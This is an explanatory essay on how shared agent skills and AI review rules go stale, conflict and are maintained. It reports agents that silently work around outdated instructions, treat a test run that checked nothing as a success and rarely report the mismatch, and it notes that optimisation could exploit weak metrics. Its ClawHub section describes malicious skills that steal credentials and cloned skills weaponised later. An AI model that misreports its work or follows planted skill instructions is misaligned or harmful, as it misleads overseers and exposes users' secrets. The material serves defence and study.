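Suppose a statistician writes a skill that contains the rule on unplanned subgroup results. The documentation on Mintlify for the tool that installs skills, together with pkg.go.dev's *skills-mgr*, gives the usual route to another team:

1. The statistician puts the skill's folder in a public GitHub repository and submits it to skills.sh so that others can find it.
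2. Someone on the other team types one command with the name of that repository.
3. The tool copies the files into the folder where the team's agent looks for skills, or creates a link there to a copy elsewhere on the computer.
4. The tool may also write a lock file, which records where the skill came from and a fingerprint of its files. The fingerprint is a short string calculated from the contents, so any edit changes it.

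Two months later, the statistician learns that the rule makes AI reviewers wrongly accuse investigators who run adaptive trials, and adds an exception. Anyone who installs the skill after that gets the corrected text. The first team may still have the old text, and its AI reviewer will repeat the false accusation until somebody checks for an update and replaces the file. If the team has edited its copy, somebody also has to merge the two versions. The statistician can't warn the team, because these steps give authors no record of who has copied their work.

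User-written guides differ on how well the tool supports updates. According to skills.sh's *Install Skills* (February 2026), the tool didn't track updates for skills installed in a single project, which was the default. But according to skills.sh's *npx-skills*, it records the source and fingerprint of those skills too. This record makes it possible to check for updates, but someone still has to remember to do it.

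### Copies that miss later corrections

In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) measured how often teams bring their copies of skills up to date. They collected 18,463 skills from skills.sh, each with at least 20 installs by early March 2026, and 23,199 skills from 5,876 software projects on GitHub. Another 1,367 registry skills had enough installs but were unavailable because their owners had deleted the repositories or made them private.

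To find copies, the researchers looked for project skills with the same name as a registry skill and compared the texts:

> similarity = 2 × length of the longest common subsequence ÷ total length of both texts

The longest common subsequence is the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other characters come in between. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Gao and colleagues counted a pair of texts as linked if it scored at least 0.1, and as nearly verbatim if it scored at least 0.99.

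They found 3,709 links, and 70.3% of these copies were nearly verbatim. The true share is probably lower, because the method misses copies that someone renamed or rewrote heavily. A copy can also score high despite a change that matters. If a team adds a 60-character line forbidding comments on style to a skill of 7,000 characters, roughly the typical length in the registry, the copy still scores 14,000 ÷ 14,060, or 0.996.

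The researchers then followed the 2,462 copies that dealt with software engineering until 4 May 2026.

| What happened to the copies | Copies |
|---|---|
| Nearly verbatim at the time of copying | 1,841 |
| The team never changed its copy afterwards | 1,295 |
| The team never changed its copy, but the author changed the original | about 520 |
| Both the team and the author made changes | 689 |
| Both made changes, and the copy did not match the updated original | 429 |

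53% of the copies never changed after adoption. Authors changed the originals of about 1,210 copies, and about 950 of those copies (nearly four in five) didn't match the new version. Some of the missed updates may have been trivial, such as a reworded sentence. But the comparison could also have missed important updates, since a copy that lacks a one-line correction may still score above 0.99.

The study also covers a period when a default install may have left no record to check against. If teams now have better tools, repeating the count with their copies would be useful.

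SpamAssassin's date rule failed in much the same way, but SpamAssassin had an update service that could have delivered the correction. With a copied skill, each team has to check for corrections itself. Under the test of rules, program and organisation, this failure is organisational, because the author has already fixed the rule and the agent applies whatever text it finds.

### What people change and what they delete

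Gao and colleagues also read 188 copies that teams had altered on adoption and 256 skills that appeared to be the teams' own work. When teams adapted a registry skill, they removed material almost as often as they added it. One team replaced the name of a programming library with the one its own project used, for example. Among the skills that teams had apparently written themselves, later additions outnumbered removals by 6.1 to 1. (The researchers compared only the first and last versions, so they couldn't see text that someone added and later took out.)

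Over nine years, EasyList's editors added about 2.4 rules for every one they removed. The two ratios measure different things, and new skills naturally grow in their first months, but volunteers and software teams both tend to add more than they remove.

People deleted the licence and the author's name from registry skills more often than any other material. A team may see no use for either, but a colleague who later finds a fault in the copy will have more trouble reporting it to the author or checking whether the author has already fixed it.

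Names inside a project also change. About 24% of the teams' own skills had changes that dealt with a renamed file or a replacement tool, compared with 5% of the altered registry copies. In one project, developers renamed a configuration file and updated the skill that referred to it. The hospital in Boston did not make the equivalent update when its code for amiodarone changed. Gao and colleagues point out that a person can notice that a manual is out of date and work around the error, whereas an agent may follow the text as written. Researchers can test this risk by giving agents deliberately outdated instructions.

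### What eight months of changes can show

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, studied far more skills, but only those whose files had more than three commits (saved sets of changes). They started with 296,051 candidate files from GitHub and had 84,200 skills left after applying this filter and removing duplicates and trivial edits.

Of these, 58.5% had fewer than five changes after creation, and 4% had more than 20. These figures overstate how much maintenance skills receive in general, because the filter had already excluded the least maintained ones. About 36% of the skills the researchers collected had fewer than two valid commits, which suggests that nobody had substantially changed them since creating them.

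The changes came in bursts. About 83% followed the previous change to the same skill within a week, and only 6% came after a gap of more than a month. Huang and colleagues think that authors adjust a skill soon after first using it, until it becomes fairly stable. The same pattern could also appear if authors lost interest.

The study covered only 1 September 2025 to 23 April 2026, just under eight months, which is too short to separate these explanations. A skill created in March could not have shown a two-month gap by then. Anthropic introduced the format only in October 2025, so no study could yet have followed skills for years. The amiodarone alert in Boston and SpamAssassin's date rule both took longer than eight months to fail, so a study this short could have missed both failures. Nobody can yet measure whether skills decay faster or more slowly than these rules did.

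The contents of the skills give some idea of what maintainers will have to work with:

- 92.5% describe what the skill does.
- 71.1% include conditions for when an agent should use it.
- 49.6% include instructions for recovering from a failure.
- 35.2% include a verification step, in which the agent checks its results.

In the subgroup skill, a verification step might require the agent to reopen the trial's registration before it reports a missing subgroup. This could prevent some false accusations, but it only checks the agent's work on one paper. A maintainer needs test cases, including negative ones, to detect when the rule itself has become wrong.

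Huang and colleagues also classified the changes to 5,628 of the most active skills. A model did most of the labelling and agreed with the researchers on about 82% of a sample. Simplification, such as deleting duplicate instructions, accounted for 13.1% of changes, so people do some pruning. Restructuring accounted for only 2.4%. XCON's history suggests that this low rate may matter later, because small additions made its rule base so convoluted that it needed a rewrite. But most skills are much shorter than XCON was, and a model might rewrite one in minutes.

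### Projects that want opposite things

A registry skill also has to fit the project that installs it, and projects disagree about what a reviewer should do. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder. Of the 401 files with at least one rule about code review, 7.0% included an instruction to check style and 7.7% included an instruction not to nitpick it.

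That is roughly 28 files against 31. A file could count in both groups, for example if it asked for checks on naming but not on formatting, and most files with review rules fall in neither. The conflict arises when projects share rules. A registry skill that requires comments on naming and formatting would suit the first group but not the second. If a project in the second group installed it, its AI reviewer would receive opposite instructions from the skill and the project's own file.

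The percentages are rough. A model sorted the statements into topics, and when Zarzycki independently labelled 60 statements, the labels matched the models' choice of specific topic only 32% to 37% of the time. Labelling errors could therefore explain the near-tie between the two groups, but they are much less likely to explain the existence of either group. Zarzycki found a similar split on whether commit messages should credit AI tools, with more projects forbidding credit than requiring it.

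The files rarely help a reader resolve such conflicts, because 74% of their instructions come without a reason. For example, a team may have banned comments on style because a program already corrects formatting, in which case the rule should be removed if the program is. Or the developers may have found the comments irritating. Someone who inherits the file can't tell which, much as a reader of MYCIN's rule on tetracycline couldn't tell that it was there to protect children's teeth. Only 10.8% of the repositories with instruction files ever included an incident or other evidence for a rule.

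### The attacks on ClawHub

The failures described so far can happen without anyone intending harm, but public registries also attract people who publish harmful skills on purpose. The best-documented attacks took place on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw can use its owner's files and accounts, and a skill it loads can use the same access.

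In early 2026, the security company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers. Their professional-looking documentation told users to install something else first, which was malware that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallet keys and the credentials that give programs access to online services.

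Other security companies confirmed the problem. According to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, Bitdefender judged about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed to be malicious, and Trend Micro separately found skills spreading the same malware. *SkillGate* (2026) cites a later, higher count of 1,184 malicious packages, about a fifth of the registry's listings.

These shares do not represent skills in general. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study of several public registries that confirmed malicious behaviour in a far smaller share of skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) also reports a much lower share on ClawHub itself by April.

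| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security's audit, early 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, April 2026 | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 | 0.9% |
| The study cited in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 from public registries | 157 | 0.2% |

The methods differ. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, the researchers used a program to pick out 2,473 suspicious skills, ran further tests and then confirmed by hand that 627 were malicious, so they would have missed any malicious skill the program did not flag. ClawHub had also grown enormously since Koi's audit. A few publishers were responsible for most of the malicious skills, so the share can rise sharply because of one prolific attacker and fall again when one account is removed.

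### How the registry responded

At the time of Koi's audit, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, first added a way for users to report skills, and the registry automatically hid any skill that more than three people had reported. Reporting could help with malware that users notice, but programs that steal passwords are designed to go unnoticed. EasyList's users were slow to report even wrongful blocks, which had visible effects. Four people could also hide a harmless skill by reporting it.

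According to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, OpenClaw announced on 7 February that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every skill on ClawHub. The service compares each skill with known malware, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts to see what they would do. The registry approves skills that the model finds harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every skill daily in case one has become harmful. OpenClaw says scanning is "not a silver bullet" and may miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

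Most of the known malicious skills disappeared. *From Instructions to Exploits* reports that only 23 of its 627 malicious skills were still identifiable in the registry by 15 July, 19 labelled "malicious" and four labelled "suspicious".

Attacks continued on OpenClaw and elsewhere. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a report by the security company Acronis on cyberattacks.

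### What a scan can miss

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared the results of three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. Scanning is difficult partly because harmless skills need many of the same powers as harmful ones. About 85% of the skills the researchers could read showed signs of needing privileged access, such as permission to run commands or use the network.

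About 78% of the skills had no stars and no comments. People may have read these skills without leaving feedback, but the next user has no one else's judgement to go on.

A skill's text needs checking as well as its code. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 44.3% of the 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March contained executable code, and the rest consisted entirely of natural language. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* that nobody can fully verify a skill before using it, because its effects depend partly on how a model interprets the text.

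Koi's list of malicious skill types included no code or paper reviewers, but a malicious review skill could be especially hard to detect. Sensible review files often list things not to report, as Anthropic's sample REVIEW.md does. A harmful exemption would look much like a reasonable one and contain no malware, so someone who knows the project has to judge whether each exemption belongs.

Security fixes are hard to confirm too. Huang and colleagues ran two scanners on 876 changes people had made to improve a skill's security. The number of serious findings usually stayed the same. It fell after 15% of the changes according to one scanner and 11% according to the other. Some of the changes may have helped in ways the scanners can't detect. Scanners also often disagree, so the result is about as much evidence about the scanners as about the fixes.

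### Copies spread attacks as well as mistakes

Some attackers have exploited people's trust in popular skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that one family of clones had been downloaded 1.7 million times. Some people may have downloaded a clone while it was still harmless, so that figure isn't a count of victims.

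Another campaign spread malware through "improved" versions of well-known coding skills. The original account is gone, but on 26 November the company AIR Security still found the malware in 487 public repositories, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Of these, 413 were forks (copies made by other GitHub users). One of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh, where it had passed three independent security audits.

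These cases complicate the advice to keep copies up to date. A team that updates automatically will get the statistician's exception for adaptive trials as well as any malicious code that someone later adds to the original, while a team that never updates will get neither. Pinning means staying on a known version until somebody has checked the next one. It lets a team take the corrections and refuse the malicious code, but only if somebody does the checking.

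### Why expert systems are little guide to sabotage

Nobody had to defend XCON against its own authors in this way, because its rules came from Digital's employees and their partners at Carnegie Mellon. The MYCIN group also knew its doctors personally. ClawHub had 17,130 authors by March 2026, and its users had no practical way to know who most of them were.

A bad rule in an expert system could also do less harm than a bad skill can. The worst an XCON rule could do was spoil an order, and technicians would often notice when they tried to assemble the machine. A skill can include programs and direct an agent that has access to passwords and private files. The expert-systems record is therefore useful on rules that become stale, conflict or omit their reasons, but it contains almost nothing on people who write rules to do harm.

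EasyList comes closer, since advertisers had a reason to defeat it. But outsiders could only exploit exceptions that honest editors had written, not add rules of their own.

Gao and colleagues look instead to npm and PyPI, registries from which programmers install packages of ready-made code. Attackers have published malicious packages there too, and a single npm package can reach more than 100,000 others that depend on it. But programmers normally don't edit a package's code and know which numbered version they have, so they can tell from a warning about one version whether they are affected. A team that has edited a skill and deleted the author's name may not realise that a warning about the original applies to its copy.

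## What changes when a language model reads and maintains the rules

An inference engine applied a faulty rule exactly as written. A language model may notice that a rule doesn't fit and try something else. It can also read pages of guidance in ordinary language and edit the rules itself. Each ability might help people who share review rules avoid a problem that expert systems had. Researchers have tested all three abilities, but mostly on coding and other tasks that a program can grade, and rarely on reviews.

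### What agents do with an outdated instruction

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three outdated lines from the instruction files of real software projects. Each line was correct until developers moved some files, and each stayed in place through later edits, 13 in one case. The researchers asked two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to fix 22 bugs. The researchers left the line outdated in some of the 732 runs, corrected it in others, and deleted it in the rest. The table counts the runs in which an agent used the old location.

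| What the outdated line gave | Left stale | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents used a stale line when their task led them to it. Every fix ended with running tests, so almost every run used the stale command. None of the tasks in the last row needed the moved file.

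The agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs. When they reached a folder that no longer existed, they usually found the new one within a few steps. The hospital software in Boston couldn't do this, and it kept looking for amiodarone's old code for more than three years.

This ability to recover hid some problems. The stale test command ran no tests because its folder was gone. The agents had passed its output through a second command to shorten it, which finished normally, so the failure looked like a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the fix tested nothing. Sonnet also typically took 7.8 steps with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one, although Mehtiyev and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory. Deleting the line didn't save any steps, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

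No agent corrected the instruction file. Of the 133 runs that used an old location, only 21 mentioned the mismatch in their final report, and none suggested changing the line. The agents had instructions to fix a bug, so they might well have corrected the file if someone had asked. But hospitals and EasyList learned of many faults from complaints, and people have no reason to complain about a fault if their agent works around it without telling them.

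### When nothing contradicts the rule

The agents could recover because they could see that a folder was missing. An outdated review rule may give no such sign. Suppose a rule requires the AI reviewer to complain whenever a paper lacks a form that the journal has since abolished. The reviewer will find the form missing and complain, without any error to show that the rule is outdated.

Mehtiyev and colleagues describe two experiments that come closer to this situation. Xu and Wu built 40 projects whose instruction files called for different coding conventions from those in the existing code. Two popular coding agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents chose the better of two practices every time the written standard agreed with the code, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard called for the worse practice.

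Xu and Wu largely solved the problem by adding one sentence that told agents to give priority to the existing code. This works for an agent that writes code, but it could make a reviewer ignore any rule that the existing code breaks, such as a team's ban on an old library that most of its code still uses.

Skills can become outdated just as quietly. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) prepared skills for 57 software projects and examined 105 new releases, chosen because they seemed likely to affect those skills. The median release in this sample made 92 lines of the project's skills wrong, and an ordinary release would probably affect fewer. An agent could still find and load the outdated skills, and nothing warned it that they described an earlier version.

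### Does more guidance help?

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. The skills contain expertise for a type of task but not the answer to any particular one. A program marks each result as a pass or a fail. Across 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, curated skills, which people had selected and checked, raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

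For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills and then attempt each task with only those.

| Model | Change with curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

All three models did worse with their own skills than with none. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, and sometimes writing them got in the way of solving the task. Other skills presented errors as fact. A model also writes Kleene's rules at GA technologies, but it starts from a human reviewer's comment about something the model missed, so the rule can contain something new.

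A typical skill from a public registry would probably help less than these curated ones. Li and colleagues also rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average gain. The gain varied by field, from 28.8 points in natural science to 9.7 in mathematics. It was also fairly small in software engineering (11.6 points), perhaps because models already know more about both fields.

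The most comprehensive skills raised the pass rate by only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for standard-length ones. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, while those with fewer gained 18 or 19. Tasks that need a lot of documentation may be harder, so length may not explain the whole difference.

Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. When Li and colleagues examined such failures, they found skills that prescribed one elaborate procedure without explaining when it applied or what simpler method to try. The skill writers had left out the exceptions, as experts often did when they stated rules for MYCIN.

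A long skill may work better if it is split into several files. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared skills written as a single file with the same content split between a short main file and further files that it pointed to. Agents passed 17 more of 410 trials with the split version. Splitting helped less when success depended on an exact format or number, so a rule such as "at most five nits" probably belongs in the main file.

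Trials of AGENTS.md files have been less encouraging. According to Mehtiyev and colleagues, Gloaguen and colleagues found that these files raised costs without consistently helping agents complete more tasks. Lulla and colleagues tried one agent on 124 pull requests and found that it typically worked faster and produced less text with the file than without it. Both results can be true, because an agent can finish sooner without succeeding more often, and can write less but still cost more if it has to read a long file. Agents solved more tasks after Shepard and Albrecht improved instruction files by testing them on artificial bugs, so a file's quality probably matters more than its presence.

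### How many rules can a model follow at once?

An inference engine could apply thousands of rules without skipping any, but language models are less reliable. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a test in which Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once and had a program check each answer. By 80 rules, almost no answer followed them all. Changing the format of the list or its place in the prompt made no real difference.

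This doesn't mean that the models ignored most of the rules. If a model follows each rule independently with probability p, the chance that it follows all n of them is:

> chance of no violation = pⁿ

With 80 rules, a model that follows each one 99% of the time will follow all of them in 45% of its answers. At 95% per rule, it will follow all of them in under 2% of its answers, although the average answer breaks only four.

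But models often follow individual rules much less reliably than that. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports a test of 15 models with up to 12 requirements each. With eight requirements, a model that met each one about 41% of the time met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Even the strongest model's success rate fell below 50% at seven requirements.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises an earlier test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues that gave models up to 500 rules, each requiring them to include a particular keyword. The best models were reliable up to a certain number of rules, then declined sharply. The limit therefore depends on how demanding the rules are, and it will probably rise as models improve.

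These tests are harsher than most reviews because every requirement applied to every answer. A REVIEW.md with 80 rules may contain only five that apply to a particular pull request. But the reviewer still has to pick out those five, and the tests don't measure how well it can do that.

The order of the rules can matter too. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), most models followed rules near the top of a list more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better with later ones. If AI reviewers from several companies read the same file, there may be no order that suits them all.

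A reminder at the end of the prompt can help a model follow instructions. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that models complied less with formatting instructions when they also had a task to do. Making the instruction more prominent and adding a reminder at the end brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%, but the reminder became unreliable when the researchers combined several instructions.

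*SciIF* (2026) tested models on scientific problems, which are somewhat closer to reviewing papers. As the number of requirements rose, nearly all the models followed them much less often, but their answers stayed about as accurate. When a model failed to comply, it had often left out evidence it was required to show. An AI reviewer could likewise judge a paper correctly but leave out the page reference that its rules require, which would make the criticism harder to check.

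### Whether agents obey a project's own rules

In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents treat the rules that real projects have written, which tests with artificial rules can't show. They collected 823 rules from the documentation of 12 open-source projects and wrote a program to check each one. They then gave the agents 500 tasks in these projects, with a link to the rules and an instruction to read them first. The agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied.

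One reason is that the agents seldom read the rules. They tried to fetch them in only 28.9% of runs, and succeeded in fewer than half of those. When Dang and colleagues put all the rules in one local file, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs. Compliance rose by 8.75 points, but the agents still broke about a third of the applicable rules. Some of these violations may be errors by the checking programs, many of which test a rule only approximately. Two engineers examined 150 of the programs and accepted 87.2%.

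Anthropic's code review service copies REVIEW.md into every reviewing agent's instructions, so the agents don't have to find the rules. But agents can break rules even after reading them. About half of the violations in otherwise successful runs were in how the agent worked, such as not running the tests before saving its changes, so a reviewer that saw only the finished code would have missed them.

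The rules varied greatly between projects. Only 12 of the 823 rules closely resembled one in another project, and some contradicted each other. Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask forbids one. Many such rules would be useless in a shared library, however well a model followed them.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, focused on rules about AI use. They gave four agents 106 issues from 49 projects. Some of these projects ban AI contributions, and others require contributors to disclose AI use or run certain checks. Without help, the agents opened the relevant rule file in only 3.5% of runs. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents.

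| What the rule requires | Without help | Rule quoted in the instruction file | After a message naming the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |

Quoting the rule helped three of the four agents with disclosure but hardly affected whether they ran the checks. A message after the violation worked much better for both, since it included the specific fault and a request to fix it. A second pass over a draft review might likewise help an AI reviewer more than another instruction would.

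Agents rarely obeyed a ban on AI contributions, even after the message. Obeying would have meant abandoning the user's task. Rules against reporting certain issues, such as a "Do not report" list, are easier to obey because the reviewer can still do the rest of its job. But the model still has to leave out issues it could have reported, and in the small trial of Kleene's rules it sometimes reported them anyway.

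### Can a model update the rules?

*Repo2Skill-Evo* also tested whether agents could repair outdated skills. Each agent received the skills for one version of a project and a full record of the changes in the next. It had to correct the outdated lines and leave the others alone. The researchers scored it on two measures:

> recall = outdated lines changed ÷ all outdated lines
>
> precision = outdated lines changed ÷ all lines changed

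Suppose 100 lines are outdated, and an agent changes 120 lines, including 75 of the outdated ones. Its recall is 75% and its precision is 62.5%. The F1 score, which combines the two, is about 68%.

The six models' average F1 scores ranged from 29.9% to 69.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. GPT-5.4 changed the largest share of outdated lines (74.6%), but nearly half of the lines it changed were not on the researchers' list. MiniMax-M2.5 changed only 22.6% of the outdated lines. Some of the extra edits may have been harmless, because the score penalises any change to a line that was still valid. Newer models would probably score higher.

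The researchers didn't test whether the repaired skills helped agents with later tasks. The agents had a complete record of what had changed, which maintainers of paper review rules usually lack. For example, when researchers in a field gradually stop trusting a statistical method, nobody publishes a list of the rules this makes obsolete.

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes a way to maintain a whole library of skills. The maintenance program uses fixed rules and makes almost no calls to a language model. It looks for duplicates, frequent failures, missing checks and skills whose outputs don't fit together, then merges, repairs or removes skills. It removes a rarely useful skill only if the library contains a duplicate, which protects skills for rare problems better than a simple usage threshold would.

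SkillOps completed 79.5% of simulated household tasks, compared with 70.6% for the best rival, but only 15.7% without a separate planning component. Song and colleagues also cleaned the library for seven other agents, changing nothing else, and success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. They had created many of the faults in their larger test libraries themselves, and all the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a much older model.

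The maintenance program would miss many important faults in review rules. It finds duplicates by matching text, so it could miss two rules that require the same thing in different words. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it can also miss complex conflicts. If one rule caps nits at five and another asks for a full list, someone has to understand both rules to see the conflict.

### Improving skills by trial and error

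Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, gave more of the work to a model. An agent improves a skill as follows:

1. It examines what went wrong when another agent used the skill on practice tasks.
2. It writes one or two new versions and gives a reason for each change.
3. It tests the new versions on the tasks.
4. A separate reviewer, which can't see the first agent's reasoning, rejects any version that changes nothing important, never gets loaded or can't work as written.
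5. The agent chooses a version and either continues or stops. It can write at most four new versions of each skill.

The agent's instructions for this procedure are also a skill, which it had improved beforehand in the same way. Tao and colleagues tested the results on 83 tasks from SkillsBench, using GPT-6 Luna. The table gives pass rates for all the tasks and for five of the eight fields.

| Tasks | No skill | Human-written skill | Skill∞ |
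|---|---|---|---|
| All 83 | 45.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Finance (9) | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |

The optimised skills did better overall by 4.3 points, but without five mathematics tasks the lead would shrink to about 1.2. The human-written skills remained clearly better in natural science, cybersecurity and finance. Specialists in these fields may know things that a model can't discover in a few attempts.

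The same model passed only 42.9% of the tasks when it wrote its own skills without this procedure. Skill∞ used far more computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. But testing each version probably made much of the difference, because failed tasks reveal specific mistakes that would go unnoticed in a skill written from memory.

### Why review is harder to optimise

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires tasks that a program can mark reliably. Software often meets this requirement because it comes with tests, but reviews meet it only in part.

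An agent could improve the rule on unplanned subgroup results by testing versions of it on papers whose registrations people have already checked. Suppose 20 papers contain an unplanned subgroup and 20 don't. One version of the rule catches 16 of the faults and raises no false alarms. Another makes the reviewer complain about all 40 papers, so it catches all 20 faults. If the program counts only the faults caught, the agent will choose the second version, which is useless. The 20 sound papers serve as negative cases, but they prevent this only if the score subtracts points for false alarms.

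People can build such a set for a rule with a fairly definite answer, but they may not agree on the answers for a rule about whether a study is important. The researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* often disagreed, so an agent that optimised a rule against one researcher's choices might learn only that person's preferences.

Easier measures include the share of comments that developers act on and the agreement with human scores, which the guideline experiment measured. An agent could improve either figure without improving the reviews. A person who chose rules by these measures could make the same mistake, but an automatic process can test many more versions of the rules, so it is more likely to find one that exploits the measure.

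Even with good tests, a change that fixes one case can break others. For *SKILLLENS*, Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who develop or maintain skills. One said that after changing a rule to fix a single failure, they also had to check whether cases that used to work now failed. Ripple-down rules protected the stored cases automatically, but an ordinary skill doesn't, so someone has to rerun the old cases and decide whether the improvement is worth any new errors.

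A workable compromise is to let a model propose changes and have people decide on them. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the project that develops Microsoft's .NET runtime. One agent investigates failed tests, and another tries to fix the causes. Every day, a third agent examines their work and the maintainers' comments, and proposes changes to the first two agents' instructions.

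In one case, the maintainers rejected an agent's attempt to change a cryptography test on a particular platform. The third agent proposed a rule that would send such problems to the specialists responsible for that part of the code. It tried to submit the change automatically and failed, but the proposal remained in the project's issue tracker. The rule took effect after people reviewed it and merged it into the shared instructions.

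## Governance practices and the failures they address

In the .NET project, an agent proposed a new rule and people decided whether to adopt it. Maintainers of a shared library also have to decide who may propose rules, how to test them, what to do when contributors disagree, and when to update or remove a rule. Organisations already use most of the practices that could settle these questions, but hardly anyone has measured the results.

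### Who may propose a rule

Anyone at Harvard can offer a skill to a shared library, which already includes one for reviewing papers. Letta's *Agent Skills Wiki* is open to contributions from AI agents as well as people. An AI reviewer can also suggest rules to the team that uses it. CodeRabbit's *Review instructions* describes a command that a developer posts to collect the past week's suggestions and open a pull request adding them to the team's settings.

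Inviting many contributors helps with elicitation, because a specialist who sees a false alarm can write down the exception while the case is fresh. It also makes more work for whoever reads the proposals. CodeRabbit's command adds suggestions without overwriting existing entries, so a team that accepts them every week will also need someone to prune the entries.

In *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior*, Mandel, Best and colleagues (2020) used Riddle Books, a maths game for children, to test whether a crowd can write good rules. Educators had written about 100 hints for an AI system to choose from. A hint that helps with one wrong answer can mislead a child who has made a different mistake, so someone had to decide where each hint was acceptable. The game had about 540 situations, so this required about 54,000 decisions.

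One group of paid online workers judged one hint in one situation at a time. Another group built rules from drop-down menus. For each rule, the program showed them one situation the rule would include and one it would exclude. The researchers spent about $109 on each method.

| | One case at a time | Written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whose answers passed the quality filter | 26 | 7 |
| Combinations marked acceptable | 269 | 1,246 |
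| Correct, in a random sample of about 100 | 24% | 41% |

Rules gave more answers for the money, and more accurate ones, but most of the answers were still wrong. The difference is also less certain than the sample size suggests, because only seven people wrote the rules and one bad rule could cause dozens of errors.

Requiring explanations was simpler and looked more promising. When workers judged single cases and had to explain every "yes" but not a "no", 87% of their "yes" answers were correct, compared with 30% without explanations. In a second experiment with explanations, 73% were correct. The 87% and 73% figures come from only 15 and 11 answers, and the researchers didn't try explanations with written rules. Extra training questions made no difference.

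A library could ask for something similar with each proposal, which would also reduce the number of rules that nobody can interpret later. For the rule on subgroups, the form might look like this:

```
rule:      Report a subgroup result that the registration did not list.
reason:    Chance alone produces some positive subgroup results.
except:    The authors call it exploratory, or the registered plan
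           allowed them to narrow the trial.
catch:     Paper A reports over-65s. Its registration lists no subgroups.
ignore:    Paper B narrowed to responders, as its registration allowed.
owner:     a named person in the clinical trials group
check by:  June 2027
```

All this takes a contributor perhaps ten minutes, which will put some people off. It also makes the file longer, though the model won't necessarily read all the added text. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) explains that Anthropic's coding tool removes certain hidden comments from CLAUDE.md before the model reads it. Maintainers can keep the owner and the review date in those comments. The reason and the exceptions should usually stay visible to the model, since they can help it with a case the author didn't foresee.

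### Who accepts it

UC San Diego's *TritonAI Skills Library* shows how an institution can check skills before it publishes them. A user chooses "Share with UCSD", checks the files for sensitive information and confirms. This opens a GitHub pull request, and someone must review the skill before it enters the library. Harvard's library works in much the same way, with a maintainer who approves each skill.

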